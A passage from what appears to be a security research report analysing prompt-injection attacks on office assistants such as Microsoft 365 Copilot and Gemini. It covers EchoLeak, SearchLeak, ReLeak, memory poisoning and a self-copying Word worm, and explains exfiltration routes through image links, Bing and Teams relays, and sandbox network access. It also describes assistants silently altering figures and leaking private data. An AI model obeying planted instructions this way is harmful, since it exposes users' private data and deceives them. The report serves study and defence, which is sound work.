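Once the model obeyed, it picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into a web address in its answer. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Anything in the context could leak, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mail, files and Teams chats. The context held less than everything the user could open, so what an attacker got would have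 depended partly on what the user was working on.

Getting the data out took the most work. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed some forms of link, so the attack worked if the user clicked one. The filter also missed some forms of image link, which load without a click, but the allowlist stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server. The researchers then searched the permitted Microsoft sites for one that could relay the data. They found a relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files and internal websites, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another relay, in Teams, required nothing from the user. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the hostile email out of its references, so the user would have had little reason to suspect the email.

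EchoLeak was called zero-click because the victim didn't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything. The victim did have to use Copilot, and Reddy and Gujral explicitly assume that the employee will at least occasionally ask it for something during normal work. Nassi and colleagues called much the same requirement "1/2-click" in their study of Google's assistants, so the different labels don't reflect a real difference in what the victim has to do. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

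Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. It had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip some kinds of links and images from incoming external content, and mention reports of a new option to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. These measures reduce what reaches the model and what data can leave, but they don't improve the model's ability to distinguish an email from an instruction.

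Ravia warns that other assistants might be open to similar attacks if they accept untrusted input. It is reasonable to think that they might also obey injected instructions and have access to private data, but the report describes tests only on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Ravia says ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The complete attack chain also relied on a gap in Copilot's link filter and on a Teams service, so an attacker who moved to Gemini would have had to find replacements for both.

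### Reprompt and SearchLeak

The security company Varonis found two attacks on products called Copilot that begin with a link instead of planted content. The link goes to a real Microsoft address and opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in, which the assistant runs immediately. Like LayerX's browser-extension attack, these aren't indirect prompt injections, though their later stages resemble EchoLeak's.

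In January 2026, Varonis published Reprompt, an attack on Copilot that begins when the user clicks a link. After the click, Copilot kept taking instructions from the attacker's server, even if the user closed the chat. Inspecting the link would not have revealed what the attacker was after, because the later requests weren't in it. The researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the Copilot chat history, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Harper, in *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*, reports that Microsoft learned of the flaw on 31 August 2025 and patched it on 13 January 2026.

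Reprompt affected consumer Copilot but not businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The article makes this distinction well below a headline that names only "Microsoft Copilot", so a company that read only the headline could have switched off its office assistant unnecessarily. Rehberger notes that more than 80 products now have "Copilot" in their names.

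An assistant's brand can mislead Google's customers too. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a later Varonis attack on consumer Copilot that could reach a victim's Gmail, Drive and Calendar if the victim had connected them. Someone who keeps all their mail with Google and has never opened Gemini could therefore have that mail stolen through Microsoft's assistant.

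Immunity to Reprompt did not reliably predict immunity to later attacks. In June 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, which used the same kind of link against Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, a feature for searching an organisation's mail, meetings and files. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that the team was surprised it worked there, given the extra protections that business products are supposed to have. In this report's terms, the attack is adapted transfer between two products of one vendor, because Varonis kept the entry technique but built a new way to get the data out.

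In SearchLeak, the link made Copilot search the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image. Copilot turned such images into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot generated it, so by then it had already requested the image. Copilot's allowlist blocked the attacker's site but permitted Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply, so Bing passed the request on to the attacker's site. Varonis's example extracted an email subject line containing a security code, and Taler writes that the attack could have reached anything the victim had access to in the organisation, including calendar entries and shared files.

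Taler describes all three weaknesses as necessary. Without the injected prompt, the attacker could not have put an image in the answer. Copilot's protection would have neutralised the image if it had acted sooner, and the allowlist would have blocked the request if Bing had not relayed it. Microsoft could therefore have stopped the attack by fixing any one of them. The late clean-up and the Bing relay have nothing to do with AI, and web security researchers have known about bugs like them for years.

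SearchLeak needed one click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw at 6.5 out of 10 and cited the click as a mitigating factor. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 on the view that no user interaction was needed, which seems to conflict with Varonis's description. But even staff who check where a link leads would have seen a real Microsoft address.

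### Miggo's calendar attack on Gemini

Miggo's attack, published on 19 January 2026, got data out of Google's suite without an image or a relay. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's description. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether Saturday is free. Gemini answers by reading the calendar, which includes the attacker's event.

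In Miggo's test, Gemini then summarised the victim's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, and created a new event with the summary in its description. The victim saw only a harmless reply about a free time slot, according to Android Authority. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, who attributes the flaw to Gemini automatically taking in event data "to be helpful".

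Whether the attacker could read the stolen data depended on calendar settings. Dataconomy (2026) reports that in many enterprise configurations the event's participants could see the new description, which would let the attacker read it. In a stricter configuration, the attacker might have learned nothing even if Gemini had obeyed every instruction. Miggo noted that Google's separate model for detecting hostile prompts failed to stop the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the flaw had been dealt with by the time of publication.

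SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack as working without user interaction, although the victim does ask the assistant a question, as with EchoLeak. Both attacks still count as zero-click.

### What the three attacks share

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Miggo's calendar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Gemini with Google Calendar |
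| Entry | Email | Link with a prompt filled in | Calendar invitation |
| What the victim does | Asks Copilot a question | Clicks the link | Asks Gemini about the schedule |
| Action | Copilot puts data from its context into an image address | Copilot searches the user's mail and puts the result into an image address | Gemini puts a summary of meetings into a new event |
| Exit channel | Image request relayed by a Teams service | Image request relayed by Bing | Event that the attacker can read |

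In each attack, the assistant used the victim's access to collect private data and then put it where an outsider could get it. EchoLeak and Miggo's attack both depended on the model treating retrieved text as an instruction, whereas SearchLeak's text reached the model as the user's own prompt. A model that perfectly separated the user's requests from everyone else's text would therefore have resisted EchoLeak and Miggo's attack but still carried out SearchLeak's instructions.

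The two Microsoft attacks send data out in the most similar ways, but fixing the Teams relay could not have stopped SearchLeak, because Bing was a different service on the same allowlist. In the demonstrations, only Google's product leaked data through a calendar event. To use that method against Copilot, an attacker would need Copilot to create an event, fill it with details of other meetings and make it visible to an outsider, all without the user objecting. To use EchoLeak's method against Gemini, an attacker would need Gemini to display outside images and Google to permit a site that relays requests. Ravia and Taler describe tests only on Microsoft's products, and the coverage of Miggo's attack concerns only Gemini. It is therefore unclear how far either method would transfer, even though the attacks begin in similar ways.

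### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it calls ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the researchers used AI agents to generate and test hostile prompts. Each attack began with an email that Copilot processed as part of a normal request, and Microsoft's XPIA protections stopped none of them. The attacks send data out through different channels.

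| Exit channel | CVE | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image request relayed by Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Link inside a file that Copilot creates | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot runs | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

The Bing attack closely resembles the last step of SearchLeak. Expert Insights reported that SearchLeak had been patched by mid-June, and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Cato notified Microsoft of the new flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft evidently had not closed every route through Bing, although the coverage doesn't establish whether the two attacks used the same Bing feature.

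The other ways to send data out don't involve the user's browser, so a browser allowlist would not have blocked them. Copilot could save a file containing a link with private data in its address, and Microsoft's background systems would follow the link, even after the chat had ended. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot can also write and run code in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. The researchers found ways to send data directly out of the sandbox, although Microsoft's documentation described it as having no outgoing network access.

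These findings complicate Rehberger's advice to concentrate on the exit, the route by which data leaves. The exit may well be the only place where a vendor can enforce controls, but each new feature can add another exit, and the vendor has to find them all. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it had an interest in saying this, but the repeated use of image relays supports the conclusion.

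Cato did not demonstrate all three ReLeak attacks working together, and it knew of no affected customers. When Infosecurity Magazine reported on ReLeak, only the sandbox flaw, with a severity score of 8.6, had a full public record. The magazine gives no attack success rates and describes no test on another vendor's assistant. ReLeak is therefore evidence that the routes by which data could leave one product were hard to block, but it doesn't show whether an attack on Copilot would work on Gemini.

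### Harm without an exit channel

The caterer could also have asked the assistant to tell Ingrid that the rival had closed for the summer. No data would leave her firm, but the false claim might still lead her to order the soup. Bargury (2024) allowed for this kind of harm in a Black Hat talk on Copilot, which listed an attack's final requirement as either a way to get data out or "a way to cause impact", whereas the lethal trifecta covers only the first.

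Håkon Måløy, a data scientist, found a flaw of this kind in Copilot in Outlook. The harms were altered meeting times and false security warnings. A wrong meeting time could cause a real loss by making someone an hour late for a negotiation, and the firm's security team would find no suspicious network request afterwards.

Microsoft's advisory of 14 July 2026, *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), confirms the flaw and credits Måløy but doesn't describe either data theft or false output. Its title describes the flaw as tampering, yet its score of 6.3 is based on a high impact on the confidentiality of data and only a low impact on its integrity, which fits theft better than false output. An administrator who relied on the advisory alone would have trouble knowing what to warn users about.

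Unlike the fix for EchoLeak, this one also requires customers to change a setting. Microsoft advises administrators to turn on marking of mail from outside the organisation, so that its protections can isolate that text and process it safely before Copilot receives it. Organisations that leave the setting off don't get this protection, and even with it on, a hostile email from a colleague's hijacked account would presumably count as internal.

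An attack that produces false output needs fewer components than one that steals data, because every office assistant can display an answer. The closest matches between vendors so far are attacks of this type. The false security warnings that 0DIN and Permiso described in Gemini and Copilot, and Zenity's phishing links in the same two assistants, needed no automatic channel for sending data out. Two pairs are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that an attack transfers more easily when it depends less on a particular product's exit channels. They also show a limit of the usual fix, since blocking images and relays does not prevent false statements in a summary.

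## Attacks that persist in memory or copy themselves between documents

An injection normally stops working when the conversation ends. When Ingrid starts a new chat, the product builds a new context, which contains the caterer's line only if the assistant retrieves that email again. An attacker can get around this limit by making the assistant save the planted instruction as a memory, which the product adds to later conversations, or write it into a file that an assistant will later read.

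A saved memory affects only one user, but it can affect any of that user's later conversations. An infected file can affect anyone who works with it, though only when an assistant reads it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which compares prompt injection attacks by the stages they complete, similarly separates persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that doesn't.

In both cases, the attacker only has to get hostile text into the assistant once. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) adds that memory attacks are harder to investigate, because the harm happens outside the conversation that caused it. By then the user may have forgotten the document or web page the text came from.

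### Recommendation poisoning

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant favourable memories in AI assistants, a practice the researchers called "AI recommendation poisoning". The businesses put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and each button was a link that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with a request to summarize the page, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If a user pressed such a button on a caterer's website in January, their assistant might recommend that caterer in June, and they would have no reason to connect the two.

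Microsoft reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts were meant to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Free tools for making the buttons were already available, promoted as a way to raise a website's standing with AI models.

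The researchers' examples of such links open Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* also describes a screenshot of a real website with buttons for six assistants, the sixth labelled "Google AI". These are mostly chatbots. The Copilot link opens the consumer product, not Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the list doesn't include Gemini in Workspace.

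Microsoft observed the links used in these attempts but did not measure how many succeeded or report what each assistant did after a click. In a demonstration, it used the method to add a fictitious website to the saved memories of at least one assistant. It did not show that any of the 31 companies had changed a real user's recommendations. It gave no success rates by vendor and wrote only that effectiveness varied between platforms and over time.

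Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) went further, reporting that the technique "worked against" all five named assistants and others. But a button for Claude is poor evidence that the method works on Claude, since a company that has already made one for ChatGPT can add another with almost no effort. Microsoft's figures show how many companies were, in effect, counting on direct transfer.

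Like Reprompt and SearchLeak, these links present the attacker's text as the user's own request. An assistant with a memory is supposed to save things when its user asks, so the method would likely transfer to any assistant that has a memory and accepts such links, unless the vendor checks the prompts in the links.

### Memory attacks on Copilot

Hostile text in a document or web page can also create a memory. Microsoft 365 Copilot gained a long-term memory in 2025, switched on by default. In Johann Rehberger's demonstrations, described on Embrace The Red, a document made Copilot save false facts about the user and a preference for Mandarin, after which Copilot answered English questions in Mandarin. A small "Memory updated" notice appeared under the user's prompt. Hostile text could also delete memories, which would let an attacker remove evidence or erase the user's real preferences.

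Rehberger then combined the memory flaw with the web-preview leak from the previous section. When a user uploaded what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary, Copilot ended the summary with a harmless question. When the user answered it, Copilot saved the attacker's instruction as a memory. In later conversations, Copilot leaked passwords and codes that the user gave it. Security researchers call this delayed tool invocation, because the hostile text enters the conversation first and the tool runs later. Rehberger writes that the delay makes attacks more reliable and sometimes defeats controls that check what the user wanted.

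Microsoft fixed the memory part of this attack in December 2025, three months before it finished fixing the preview leak. Either fix would have stopped the lasting theft, but in the months between them, a hostile document could still leak data during the conversation in which Copilot read it. The findings share the identifier CVE-2026-24299.

Consumer Copilot has its own memory tools, and Rehberger also used a hostile file to make it write to that memory. Microsoft reported a fix on 6 December. Copilot in Outlook had no memory when he last checked, so the attack could not have worked there, however the model responded.

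Rehberger's Copilot write-up cites his 2025 report on making planted instructions persist in Gemini's memory. Memory attacks have thus worked on assistants from both Microsoft and Google. The write-up does not report trying the same document on both, so this is evidence of adapted transfer only.

Håkon Måløy, who found the tampering flaw in Outlook's Copilot, disclosed a different route into memory in June 2026. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, a malicious web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. The memory then followed the user across web and work sessions until somebody deleted it. Microsoft's fix reached every customer without any action on their part. (iTnews also reports that the Outlook flaw could put internal material into replies to an attacker, which would explain why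 Microsoft's advisory gave so much weight to confidentiality.)

Varonis used a web page in much the same way against consumer Copilot, as part of the attack that could reach a victim's connected Google account. Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026) reports that the planted memories survived a password change, the closing of all sessions and re-registration of the device. This makes sense because those steps remove an intruder from an account, and this attack didn't leave one there. The user had to delete the entry in the memory settings.

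Varonis reported its findings in December 2025, the month Microsoft fixed Rehberger's memory attack on the same product. Microsoft added some protections in February 2026 and completed the fix on 18 August. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo* reports that Varonis found no evidence of real attacks. The overlap in dates suggests that protecting memory from uploaded files did not protect it from web pages.

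Rehberger also objected that, according to Microsoft's April 2026 documentation, changes to memory were not recorded in the audit logs that companies use to investigate incidents. By June, Microsoft had published a post describing a log entry for each memory update and checks on text before Copilot saves it. The post credits Rehberger as the first to find the cases it was based on, followed by Måløy and Gal Zror.

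Attacks may soon persist in places other than memory. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) discusses "skill poisoning" in Copilot Cowork, which a speaker from Altered Security presented at a conference. A skill is a saved set of instructions that an agent reuses for a particular kind of task, so a hostile change to one could outlast the session in which it was made.

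### A Word document that copies its instructions

In his third disclosure, on 28 July 2026, Måløy described an attack that used no memory feature. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post on his blog En Klype Salt, showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot alter a new document and copy the instructions into it. The new document could then do the same to the next one, which makes the attack a worm.

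The attack begins when Copilot uses the hostile document as source material for a draft or an edit. The instructions are formatted so that a person won't notice them, but Word removes colour and font size before it sends text to the model, so the model receives them with the rest of the text. In Måløy's test, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report. It also copied the full hidden text into the report and did not tell the user about either change.

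Copilot can use a hostile file that the user didn't choose. The Hacker News reports that it can also find sources through Work IQ, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that selects relevant material from a user's work. In one test, Copilot searched the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, for a quarterly report. It found and used the hostile document, a market analysis stored outside the folder that held the other sources. This route works only if Work IQ selects the file as relevant, much as EchoLeak worked only if Copilot's search retrieved the right email.

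Måløy then removed the original document and started a second draft, for the next quarter, with only the altered report attached. Copilot halved the figures again and added the hidden text to the new draft. This second test distinguishes the attack from an ordinary injection because the hidden text now came from a report that an employee had produced inside the company. Advice to distrust outside files would not have helped the person who used that report.

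He illustrates the risk with an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted but compromised website. She uses it to draft a financial report and shares that with colleagues, who draw on it for their own reports. Anyone who later notices a wrong figure would have to trace it back through several apparently legitimate documents, and the first one might no longer be available.

The worm spreads to another document only when somebody drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected document is in the model's context. It is therefore not zero-click, and its speed depends on how often people reuse one another's documents. A quarterly report might infect one successor every three months, while a popular template could infect dozens of documents in a week. The press accounts report no attacks outside Måløy's tests and give no attack success rate.

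### 144 days of fixes

Måløy originally gave Microsoft 90 days before he would publish. Two extensions brought the total to 144.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and begins work on a fix |
| 3 April | The first fix goes live with a new editing feature, Edit with Copilot |
| 9 April | Måløy confirms that his original wording no longer works, but gets the attack to work with a new version |
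| 10 April | Microsoft opens a second case |
| 8 June | Måløy moves publication to 15 July at Microsoft's request |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 as a second fix |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the full attack on GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

The version that worked on 9 April also gave Copilot a different task, which was to manipulate financial figures. After the July result, Måløy offered Microsoft another two weeks, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. He then published a description of the attack but withheld the payload.

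Microsoft said, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher", in a reply that TechRadar quotes from The Register. It said it uses several layers of safeguards, which it keeps strengthening, to block malicious instructions and keep Copilot to the user's request. It advised customers to install updates, be careful with content from unknown sources and review AI-generated content before using or sharing it. It gave no date for a complete fix. The Hacker News found no CVE or separate Microsoft advisory on the Word attack.

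Måløy's claim that the attack still worked and Microsoft's statement could both be true, despite seeming to contradict each other. Microsoft may have meant the specific prompts Måløy had submitted, while he meant the general method.

### Blocking a payload and closing a pattern

A vendor can block a specific payload without closing the attack pattern, because an attacker may still make the method work by changing the text. On 9 April, one of Måløy's payloads failed and another succeeded against the same feature. A tester with only the first payload would have concluded that Microsoft had solved the problem.

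The same mistake is easy to make when comparing vendors. Måløy's original payload had stopped working on Copilot, although Copilot was still vulnerable. If somebody had then tried it on another company's assistant and it had failed, they could have wrongly concluded that the other assistant was more secure.

The July upgrade was a broader measure than the April fix, since a new model might resist many wordings at once, but it did not stop this type of attack either. The Hacker News reports that Måløy used modified instructions on GPT-5.6, which this report calls adapted transfer. It is unclear whether the upgrade made the attack harder, because none of the press accounts gives the number of versions he tried before one worked. Both models came from OpenAI, so his results don't show whether the attack would work in Word when Copilot runs on Claude.

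Måløy argues that the problem isn't limited to any one model, because a model has to read a document to decide whether it is hostile, and reading it exposes the model to the instructions. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* quotes him comparing this to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe. He doesn't think a second model would solve the problem, because it would have to read the same text.

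The argument is a good reason not to expect certainty from a model's judgement, but a weaker reason to think that nothing could stop this particular worm. Ordinary software can check a finished document for hidden text without interpreting it. Such a check would stop the hidden copying, but it wouldn't restore the halved figures, and an attacker might respond by making the instructions look like boilerplate. Måløy suggests that generated documents should carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits, which would help investigators trace an infection but would not prevent one.

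Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) states that no complete mitigation exists for this class of attack across comparable products. This is reasonable as a description of how language models work, but Malwarebytes bases it on those products' shared design and reports no test of the Word attack on any of them.

### Morris II and email assistants

Researchers had built a self-copying prompt two years before Måløy's disclosure. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes one, Morris II, that spreads between email assistants. It is named after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

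Like Copilot, the assistants in the study retrieved relevant messages for the model before it wrote. The worm is text in an email. One part is meant to make the model obey, another tells it to repeat the whole text in its output, and a third specifies the harm. The recipient's assistant stores the email automatically. When the assistant later retrieves it to help draft a message, the model copies the text into the draft along with private data from its context. The next recipient's assistant stores that message, and the process can repeat.

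*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later review, summarises the tests of Morris II. The researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails became public after it collapsed. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, Morris II could spread if people sent many messages, but this was a controlled experiment, and nobody has reported Morris II on a public email system.

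The worm spreads only if the application stores, retrieves and processes the message automatically, as the review points out, although the paper calls it zero-click. If an assistant drafts a reply but waits for the user to send it, she has a chance to stop the spread if she reads the draft closely enough to notice the extra text.

Tom's Hardware's *AI worm infects users via AI-enabled email clients* reports that the researchers disclosed their findings to Google and OpenAI. Two of them, Cohen and Nassi, later worked on the Gemini study by Nassi and colleagues, which proposed an email worm but did not build one. So neither project demonstrated a worm spreading through Gemini in Workspace.

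### What document spread would need in another suite

For Måløy's attack to work in another office suite, the assistant would have to use existing files when drafting new ones, and the model would have to receive text that readers don't see. The model would then have to follow both the harmful instruction and the instruction to copy the text. The copy would have to be accurate, since a loose paraphrase might lose the part that makes the next assistant copy it again. The product would have to let the assistant write that text into a file where the user wouldn't notice it. Finally, somebody would have to use the new file in another AI-assisted draft.

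Google Workspace probably meets the first condition. It certainly meets the last, because people in every office reuse documents. 0DIN's report showed that Gemini could follow instructions hidden in an email, but not that it would copy them into a new document or that a second Gemini session would follow them there. Måløy's tests covered only Word, and none of the other studies described here tested whether an attack could spread between documents in Google Docs.

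A worm could also reach a second suite inside a file. Suppose Ingrid's firm uses Copilot, and she sends an infected report to Tomas, whose firm uses another vendor's assistant. If Tomas uses the report to draft a new document, the hidden text has to work on his assistant unchanged, because no attacker is there to reword it. The worm would therefore need direct transfer to spread from one vendor's customers to another's, unless the attacker had written the text for several assistants. The hidden text would also have to survive any conversion between file formats.

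Some evidence suggests that self-copying text can spread between products. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that moved between different agent frameworks (software for running AI agents) through files that the agents saved and later read. The researchers report three-hop chains across platforms and designed their payloads to survive summarising and paraphrasing. But those agents read and wrote files without human involvement. In an office suite, the chain would stop as soon as someone wrote the next report without an assistant.

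## How transfer between assistants is tested

The reports described so far show that some attack patterns work on both Copilot and Gemini, but none gives a transfer rate. To measure how often an attack transfers, a tester has to plan the comparison before running the attacks.

### Three designs

A tester can send the same payload to different products, run the same product on different models, or adapt one attack pattern to each product.

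Testers measure direct transfer by sending the same payload to different products. If the caterer's line goes unchanged to Ingrid's assistant and to Tomas's in the same week, the result shows what an attacker could achieve with a single mass mailing. It doesn't show why the assistants differ. It can also make the second assistant look safer than it is, because the tester has usually refined the payload on the first.

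Running one product on two models, as Copilot in Excel allows, comes closer to isolating the model's effect. If an attack works with one model and fails with the other, the model is probably the cause, provided Microsoft uses the same filters and system instructions for both. Researchers can also keep the model and change the software around it to isolate the effect of the product layer. Neither test directly answers Ingrid's question about switching from one vendor's suite to another's.

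In an adaptation test, the tester may reword the payload or replace a stage for each product, so the result depends on the tester's skill and patience. A failure may mean that the product resists the attack or that the tester stopped too soon. A fair test therefore allows the same number of attempts or hours on each product and reports how many each success took.

### The transfer rate and the base rate

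Suppose a tester writes 100 versions of the caterer's calendar request and sends each one once to assistant A and once to assistant B. Twenty succeed on A, 12 on B, and eight on both.

| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on A | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Fails on A | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The transfer rate from A to B, P(success on B | success on A), is the probability that a payload succeeds on B given that it succeeded on A. Here it is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The base rate, P(success on B), is the share of all payloads that succeed on B, here 12%.

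If success on A and success on B were unrelated, about 2.4 of the 20 payloads that worked on A would also have worked on B. Eight did, which is 3.3 times as many. Only 5% of the 80 payloads that failed on A worked on B, so an attacker who can test only on A would learn something useful about B. The transfer rate from B to A is 8 out of 12, or 67%, which is also 3.3 times the base rate of 20% on A. This ratio is always the same in both directions, even when the transfer rates differ.

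A transfer rate of 40% means little without the base rate. If 40 of the 100 payloads had worked on B, we would expect eight of the 20 that worked on A to work on B by chance alone. A tester who sends B only the payloads that worked on A can't calculate the base rate, because B never receives the other 80. Several of the large tests below work this way.

The tester should also rerun the successful payloads on A. If only half of them work the second time, a 40% success rate on B is nearly as high as the rate on A.

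### Rates along the chain

A single rate for the whole attack doesn't show where transfer failed. In another invented case, an attack that steals data has these success rates at each stage, counting only the attempts that reached it:

| Stage | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Obedience | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Action | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Outcome | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whole chain | 19% | 0% |

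The success rate for the whole chain is the product of the rates for the four stages, so on A it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.19. On B it is zero because B's vendor has closed the exit channel. A tester who recorded only stolen data would report that the attack doesn't transfer, although B's model follows the injected instructions almost as often as A's. If the attacker found another exit channel on B that worked 90% of the time, the attack would succeed there in 16% of attempts.

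Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest provides real figures for a similar chain. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe how 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. Each participant wrote an email that was supposed to make the assistant send a message of its own. To succeed, the assistant had to retrieve the email, the defences had to miss it, and the model had to call the email tool with the right recipient and content. The contest's main phase produced these results:

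| Stage reached | Submissions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved | 362,000 | 98% |
| Missed by the defences | 180,000 | 50% |
| Email tool called | 7,200 | 4% |
| Right recipient | 6,100 | 85% |
| Right content | 3,000 | 49% |

Fewer than 1% of submissions completed the chain. Retrieval looks easy partly because two of the four difficulty levels guaranteed it.

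These figures also show a danger in combining stage rates from separate tests. Multiplying the rates gives the correct overall rate only if each one is measured on the attempts that got through the previous stage. The organisers recorded what the model did even with emails that the defences caught. It called the tool for 19% of those emails, compared with 4% of the emails the defences missed, so the emails that worked best on the model were easier to catch. Across all retrieved emails, the model called the tool for about 11%, and the defences missed half. Multiplying those two figures predicts that 5.6% would get past the defences and trigger the tool, but only 2% did.

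Abdelnabi and colleagues also distrust the attack success rate as a measure of difficulty in a contest. Teams sent many failed emails to one level and then reused a successful one elsewhere, so the rate partly reflected where they spent their time. They prefer a team success rate, the share of teams that eventually solved a level out of those that attempted it. On the level that required stealing a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of teams eventually beat a text classifier and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across levels, the teams that beat the classifier averaged 89 failed submissions before their first success. An attack that fails nearly every time can therefore still be a realistic threat if the attacker keeps trying.

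### What five successes in five can show

Security companies often report only a handful of runs. If an attack works five times in five, the best single estimate of its success rate is 100%, but a less reliable attack could easily have produced the same result. The usual 95% confidence interval extends down to about 48%, the rate at which five successes in five would happen only 2.5% of the time (the fifth root of 0.025).

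The same method gives a lower bound of 2.5% for one success in one attempt. Five failures in five attempts give an upper bound of 52%, so they would be a very poor basis for telling Tomas that his assistant is safe. A tester would need 72 failures in a row to bring that bound down to 5%. In the invented case, eight successes among 20 payloads give a transfer rate of 40%, with an interval from about 22% to 61%. All these figures assume that attempts are independent and that the product doesn't change between them.

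*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security company PromptArmor in May 2026, reports a result of "5 for 5" for the attack mentioned earlier, in which Cowork sent the user a message that leaked data when opened. PromptArmor planted the instructions in a skill file that the user had uploaded. When she asked for a review of her week's work, Cowork collected download links for her files and sent them to her in a Teams message. Anyone with those links could download the files.

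The five successes are five trials of this whole chain. They don't measure the chance of getting someone to upload a hostile skill file. The news site AI Beat instead reported a five-for-five success rate "across all tested frontier models", which sounds like five different models.

PromptArmor first ran the attack on the automatic setting, which chose between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then selected Opus 4.7 directly, and the same injection still worked. Opus searched more thoroughly than the automatic setting had, so it leaked more documents. PromptArmor doesn't break the five trials down by setting or report which model handled each automatic run.

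This is a small example of one product tested on two models, both from Anthropic. It is good evidence that selecting Opus 4.7 didn't prevent the attack, but it provides no evidence about Cowork running on an OpenAI model. The 48% lower bound applies only to PromptArmor's setup.

PromptArmor had already stolen files through Anthropic's Claude Cowork by getting the assistant to upload them to an attacker's Anthropic account (*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Microsoft built Copilot Cowork on Claude Cowork, according to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork*, so the two products are well suited to a test of the same attack on both. But PromptArmor sent the files out through a different channel on each. The two attacks therefore support the claim that a broad method, stealing files through planted instructions, can transfer when adapted to another product, but they don't measure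 how often it transfers.

### The same hidden text on two vendors' assistants

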